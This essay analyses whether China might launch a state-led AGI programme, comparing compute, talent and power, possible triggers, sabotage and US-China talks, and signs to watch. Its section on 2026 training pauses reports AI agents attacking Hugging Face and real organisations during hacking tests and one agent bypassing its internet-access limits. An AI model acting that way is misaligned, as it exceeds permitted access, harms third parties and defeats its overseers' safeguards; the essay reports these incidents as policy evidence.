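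Some scholars think that adoption matters more than having the best model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained economic leadership more by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies than by inventing them first. The United States overtook its rivals in the late nineteenth century partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, even though Germany led in advanced chemistry. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is better at inventing technology than at spreading it, so his theory doesn't necessarily favour China. Kristy Loke, writing for Asia Society, thinks China's leaders expect AI to bring enough benefits for everyone and reject the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive.

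Ding's cases are strong evidence about electricity and machine tools, which were of little use until factories had reorganised around them and workers had learned new skills. AGI in the strong sense could do much of that reorganising itself. It might also speed up AI research, so that a six-month lead would grow. But if AI's benefits keep arriving gradually, China can do well with models that are six months behind and cost a twelfth as much, and it has little reason to pay for a crash programme.

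### A central programme against American companies

The comparison below uses a hypothetical Chinese programme with the money in the reported data-centre plan and a pool of a million H100-equivalents. "Measured" means someone has counted or directly observed the thing. "Estimated" means the figure rests on partial data, plans or one party's account. "Conjectured" means it is a judgement about something that hasn't happened.

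| | Chinese central programme | US companies |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $59 billion a year (conjectured) | About $725 billion planned by four companies for 2026 (estimated) |
| Chips | 1 million H100e (conjectured) | About 5 million at Google alone, end of 2025 (estimated) |
| Power | More than 400 gigawatts of new capacity in China in 2024 (measured) | An eighth as much new capacity, and long waits for grid connections (measured) |
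| Talent | Most leading researchers already in China (conjectured) | 87 of 100 Chinese-born researchers still there after six years (measured) |
| Speed of decision | Weeks to take over chips, longer to change a failing method (conjectured) | Days for one company to stop its own training (measured) |
| Variety of approaches | One, or a few teams with separate budgets (conjectured) | Three leading companies with similar methods (estimated) |
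| Secrecy | High, at some cost to research (conjectured) | Secret methods, but models that outsiders can question and copy (estimated) |
| Ability to pause | One order could stop everything, with no known example (conjectured) | Partial pauses of several weeks in 2026 (measured) |

Nearly every entry for China is conjecture, because no such programme exists. The comparison probably makes the imagined programme look better than it would be, because years of public reporting have exposed American companies' weaknesses and the programme has had no chance to fail.

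The American spending total is also less useful than it looks, because nobody can direct all four companies' money to one model. The American advantage in chips is harder to discount. 80,000 Hours puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, while Epoch's estimate of where chips have ended up since 2022 implies about seven times. Even on the lower figure, one American company can use more computing power than China has in total.

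China's ability to attract AI researchers depends partly on chips. The figure of 87 comes from research cited by Qian, which followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and checked where they were in 2025. She says Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and that a shortage of computing power leaves their researchers less free to try new ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. Merging several Chinese laboratories would make up some of the difference in staff, but the larger team would also have to divide the pooled computing power among more experiments.

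A secret programme could still learn from American models by distillation, for as long as American companies failed to block it.

### The pauses of 2026

American companies have shown that they can pause some AI training. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. After Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the company stopped external evaluations of hacking and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

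In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident of better safeguards, according to the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that the company later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

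No official had ordered the pauses, and they had real costs. But both companies paused because their own systems had misbehaved, which is easier to justify to investors than stopping because a future model might be dangerous. Their rivals carried on. Elon Musk's xAI released a new model on 12 August, and Anthropic released one on 22 September, days before OpenAI's broadest pause. So although the pauses are good evidence that one company can stop for a few weeks, they give little reason to think the whole industry could stop for a year.

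The United States also kept its lead through the pauses. Two weeks is less than a tenth of a six-month lead, and in late November Anthropic's best model was still 18 points ahead of Moonshot's on the Artificial Analysis index. A longer pause would be harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and none had a clear answer.

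The Party could stop a central programme for as long as it liked, but it might not want to. According to Asia Society, Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of following rules, and El Financiero reports that neither Beijing nor the Trump administration seems inclined to slow down.

Outsiders know about the American pauses because the companies announced them and victims such as Hugging Face could speak publicly. If a secret Chinese programme paused, nobody in Washington could be sure that it had, so American companies would have little reason to pause in return.

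## What could start such a programme and how it would be noticed

China's leaders could start an AGI programme without an outside prompt, but so far they don't seem to have thought one worthwhile. Some event would probably have to convince them that AGI was near, that China's companies would reach it too slowly or could not be trusted with it, and that the goal justified diverting chips from other users. Four events could plausibly do this: an openly national AGI project in the United States, an American model with alarming military or hacking abilities, a Chinese breakthrough, and a war or blockade over Taiwan.

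### An American national project

Suppose Congress funded the crash programme that its advisory commission recommended in 2024. Chinese diplomats, spies and scientists would report on it. The Politburo might reason that the US government had seen unreleased models and would not spend so much unless AGI was close. That would probably persuade Chinese leaders more than anything a Chinese founder could say.

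Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reported from a two-week trip to China that the country had considerable technical competence but little funding or political will for AGI. Most of the people he asked didn't know what might make the government take AGI seriously. One suggestion was that a high-profile, state-led American project would do so fastest, especially if its explicit goal was US dominance. Todd concluded that calls for an American "Manhattan Project" could easily defeat their own purpose.

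This evidence is thin because it comes from informal conversations held before the American models of 2026 existed. There is some historical support, since Stalin gave the Soviet bomb programme top priority after Hiroshima, and China stepped up its weapons research after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade. But both governments were reacting to an attack, which is much harder to dismiss than a budget.

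Washington has also moved partway towards a national project without provoking a visible Chinese one. Officials compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, and in November 2026 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders at a meeting chaired by Xi that the United States led the world in "superintelligence", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Trump uses that word for AI in general, so Beijing has good reason to discount the remark. It would be harder for Beijing to dismiss a merger of the leading American laboratories, but even then a shortage of chips might lead China to invest in chip factories first.

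*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for deeper government involvement, claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If so, Beijing would probably learn of a national project even if Washington tried to keep it secret to avoid provoking China. The claim also supports starting such a project, because the government might guard the laboratories better than the companies do.

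### An alarming American model

Something close to such a trigger has already happened. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, which can automatically find security flaws in software, but did not give China access. Officials in Beijing feared that the United States could use such models as offensive weapons, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

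Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that the government responded by pushing Chinese companies to match Mythos. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the government also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology.

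In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) notes that Chen gave no example of an attack. Agence France-Presse reported that he also called for self-reliance in advanced chips and said the war between the United States and Iran had shown how much AI now matters in battle. He did not discuss slowing AI down.

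The alarm reached ministers, who relied on the existing companies to deal with it. The Business Times' sources said Beijing was not preparing immediate action against American developers and wanted a fairly warm atmosphere before Xi's visit to Washington. This episode is the best available evidence of how China's leaders react to an alarming model, and it counts against the idea that one such model would be enough to start a state programme.

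The best-documented Chinese reaction to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came from companies. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot were among the laboratories trying to extract its abilities through distillation. As long as distillation works, it is a much cheaper way to catch up than a national project.

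Zhipu said in August that it had matched Mythos, though Epoch AI estimated in October that the company's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best models at hacking. If officials believe Zhipu, they have less reason to take over. They would have more reason if American companies managed to block distillation and Chinese models fell visibly behind, or if someone used an American model to shut down a Chinese power grid. After such an attack, Beijing's first priority would probably be cyber defence, and leaders would still have to be persuaded that AGI was the answer.

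### A Chinese breakthrough

A good model alone would not make AGI look close. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026, but newer models had pushed it to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Days after K3's launch, Xi favoured open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai, which ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes.

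A system that could do most of the work of AI research would be far more persuasive. Mint reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July that the company would spend the next two years on systems that can improve themselves. If Zhipu succeeded, officials would probably hear about it quickly, because developers keep in regular informal contact with regulators. But nearly everyone able to explain the result to the Politburo would have a stake in it, since Tang would want chips and his rivals would want the leaders to think he was exaggerating.

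ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes what Beijing might do with a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. In its most drastic scenario, the state keeps the full version of a fictional Zhipu model for government and military use, and the public gets a weakened one. The state then helps to "persuade" other developers to sign over computing power to Zhipu, including machines they rent in Southeast Asia. Three of ChinaTalk's writers gave this scenario a probability of 10% to 20%, while a fourth, Irene Zhang, gave it 45%. Even this scenario would count as a state-led AGI programme only if the state's goal became AGI rather than cyber weapons.

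The writers disagree mainly about what the Party has learned from its past. Zhang points to its caution and its long record of secret strategic projects. Jordan Schneider thinks the crackdown on technology companies taught Xi that the state can't produce such breakthroughs alone. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that China already has the institutions to handle a dangerous model fairly smoothly. Officials could delay its release, as they did with chatbots in 2023, without taking over a laboratory.

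A private breakthrough would also weaken the case for replacing the company that made it. The government would be more likely to guard that company's researchers, restrict its model and give it other companies' chips. If the company then needed more chips than it could buy, this protected national champion could become a state programme within a year or two.

### A war or blockade over Taiwan

A war would make leaders more willing to mobilise than anything else would. The government could requisition data centres, and few people would object to the cost. But a war over Taiwan could also disrupt the supply of chips. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. The island imports almost all its fuel, so even a blockade without fighting could stop production once fuel ran low.

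Suppose a war began at the end of 2026 and stopped all new supplies of AI chips outside China. The world would have about 50 million H100e. If the United States had 72% of them, the share Epoch gives for chips delivered since 2022, it would have 36 million, compared with about 3.3 million in China. Suppose also that China kept adding 1 million a year, roughly what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2028 with Chinese memory alone. After three years, China would have 6.3 million, and the United States would have just under six times as many, down from about eleven times at the start of the war.

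A war would therefore improve China's relative position but worsen its own chip shortage. The calculation overstates China's position, because SMIC still needs foreign chipmaking machines, spare parts and chemicals, which sanctions would cut off. Chinese companies would also probably lose the computers they rent abroad, while the United States would still get some new chips from TSMC's factory in Arizona.

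In a war, chips would also have more urgent uses. The armed forces would want computing power within days for intelligence, drones and hacking, while an AGI programme might produce nothing for years. Commanders would have little reason to give up chips for it in a short war, but if the fighting lasted long enough, leaders might become desperate enough to try. War is the trigger most likely to put China's computing power under central control, but the armed forces would probably get much of it.

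The programme might instead begin after the fighting. If sanctions lasted and China had no prospect of buying foreign chips again, it might concentrate its resources on AGI, much as it returned to weapons research after losing access to Western technology in 1989.

### Sabotage or talks

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against an American Manhattan Project for AGI. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, the paper warns that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce retaliation from China, possibly a cyberattack. A country that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance has little to lose by interfering first. It could corrupt a training run, hack a data centre or, in the extreme case, bomb one. The paper argues that if every government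 knows this, none should attempt such a bid. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fortune (2025) reports that the paper proposes deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead of a race.

A single huge site for a Chinese programme would also be an easy target, particularly if it depended on a few power lines. Spreading the work over many sites would make the programme safer but would slow training.

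Critics doubt that deterrence would work as it does with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, but outsiders can't see when a training run is close to superintelligence, so a saboteur might strike too early or too late. The damage might not last. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. A laboratory with copies of its model stored elsewhere could also resume work, probably in greater secrecy. And bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the war that the policy was meant to prevent. Sabotage therefore looks like an unreliable way to stop a programme, but a frightened government might still try it.

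The alternative is talks between the US and China. In September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

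Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not be allowed to launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In the same week, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to chips and rented computing power. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

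Nothing announced so far limits training runs or obliges either country to disclose a national AGI project. The incident channel could still help in a crisis, for example by letting Beijing ask whether an attack by an American AI agent was deliberate. A deeper agreement would be difficult while the chip controls last. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks in WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) what cooperation on safety would look like when one side is restricting the other's computing power.

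### What could be hidden

A government could easily hide the purpose of its research. The same chips can train a chatbot, a hacking tool or a model intended to be AGI, and satellite images can't show which. Zhang argues that a frontier model is in many ways easier to hide than the mines and factories of Mao's secret projects, because so many Chinese companies now run large AI systems that one more would hardly stand out. Even specialists don't know exactly how much computing power China has.

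Famous AI researchers are harder to hide. China has few of them, they know each other, and many have worked abroad. A project could give junior staff false names, as the lithography project in Shenzhen did, but colleagues would notice if twenty well-known scientists stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin.

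Large construction projects are almost impossible to hide. A site for a million H100e would need more than 2 gigawatts, as well as substations, cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can photograph. Chip orders on that scale would also leave traces. If one buyer took half of Huawei's output, other customers would wait longer and pay more, which could show up in the accounts that some of them publish.

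Pooling existing chips would avoid most new construction, but users would notice if companies had to ration access to their chatbots or postpone new models. An early stage in which laboratories only shared information could stay secret much longer. China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad for about six years before Reuters revealed the Shenzhen prototype.

### CSET's proposal for a watchboard

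In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues proposed that the United States use public sources, many of them in Chinese, to monitor China's progress towards general AI. They built a database of people, institutions and research, and a prototype "watchboard" meant to help analysts follow and perhaps forecast events. Their first list covered about 30 organisations in three fields: mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces.

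The main advantage of this list is its breadth. It would cover work like BIGAI's and the Wuhan project, which analysts would miss if they watched only chips and power lines. A database of researchers could also reveal when they suddenly stop publishing, which is the sign that Flyorov noticed.

Public sources are least useful once a government decides to keep a programme secret. Hannas and colleagues admit that they may have overlooked an important development in a provincial laboratory or one "hiding in plain sight". The term 通用人工智能 is so broad that counting its uses would cause many false alarms. A watchboard would need evidence about chips, money and electricity as well.

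### Signs to watch for

The thresholds below are rough judgements, set high enough to exclude most of what China is already doing.

| Sign | What would count | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Official goal | A central document that sets human-level AI as a goal and gives it a budget and a leader | The drafters meant general-purpose AI |
| Chip orders | One buyer takes more than half of Huawei's AI chips for six months | A telecoms operator is stocking the national computing network |
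| Imports | Beijing lets a single state buyer import several hundred thousand H200s | Relief for a chip shortage, or part of a trade deal |
| Sites and power lines | More than 2 gigawatts for computing at one site, with its own power supply and no named commercial customer | A province has overbuilt, or a cloud company wants privacy |
| Researchers | Twenty leading researchers from at least three laboratories stop publishing within six months | Companies are protecting trade secrets |
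| Rationing | Three big companies cut AI services at once, with no fall in chip supplies | Demand has grown faster than expected |
| Control of companies | The state takes voting control of two or more leading laboratories | Rescues of companies in financial trouble |

No single sign would prove much. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a programme has begun. A sign that is three times as likely with a programme as without one would raise that to about 14%, and three independent signs of that strength would raise it to about 59%. But chip orders, imports and new sites would all increase in an ordinary data-centre boom, so together they might count for little more than one sign. A large chip order, a group of silent researchers and a change in who controls DeepSeek would be much stronger evidence, because it is hard to think of one innocent explanation for all three.

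If the United States waits for that much evidence, it could lose several months of warning. Acting on less could be worse, because an American crash programme launched in response to an ordinary Chinese data centre might persuade Beijing to start one of its own.
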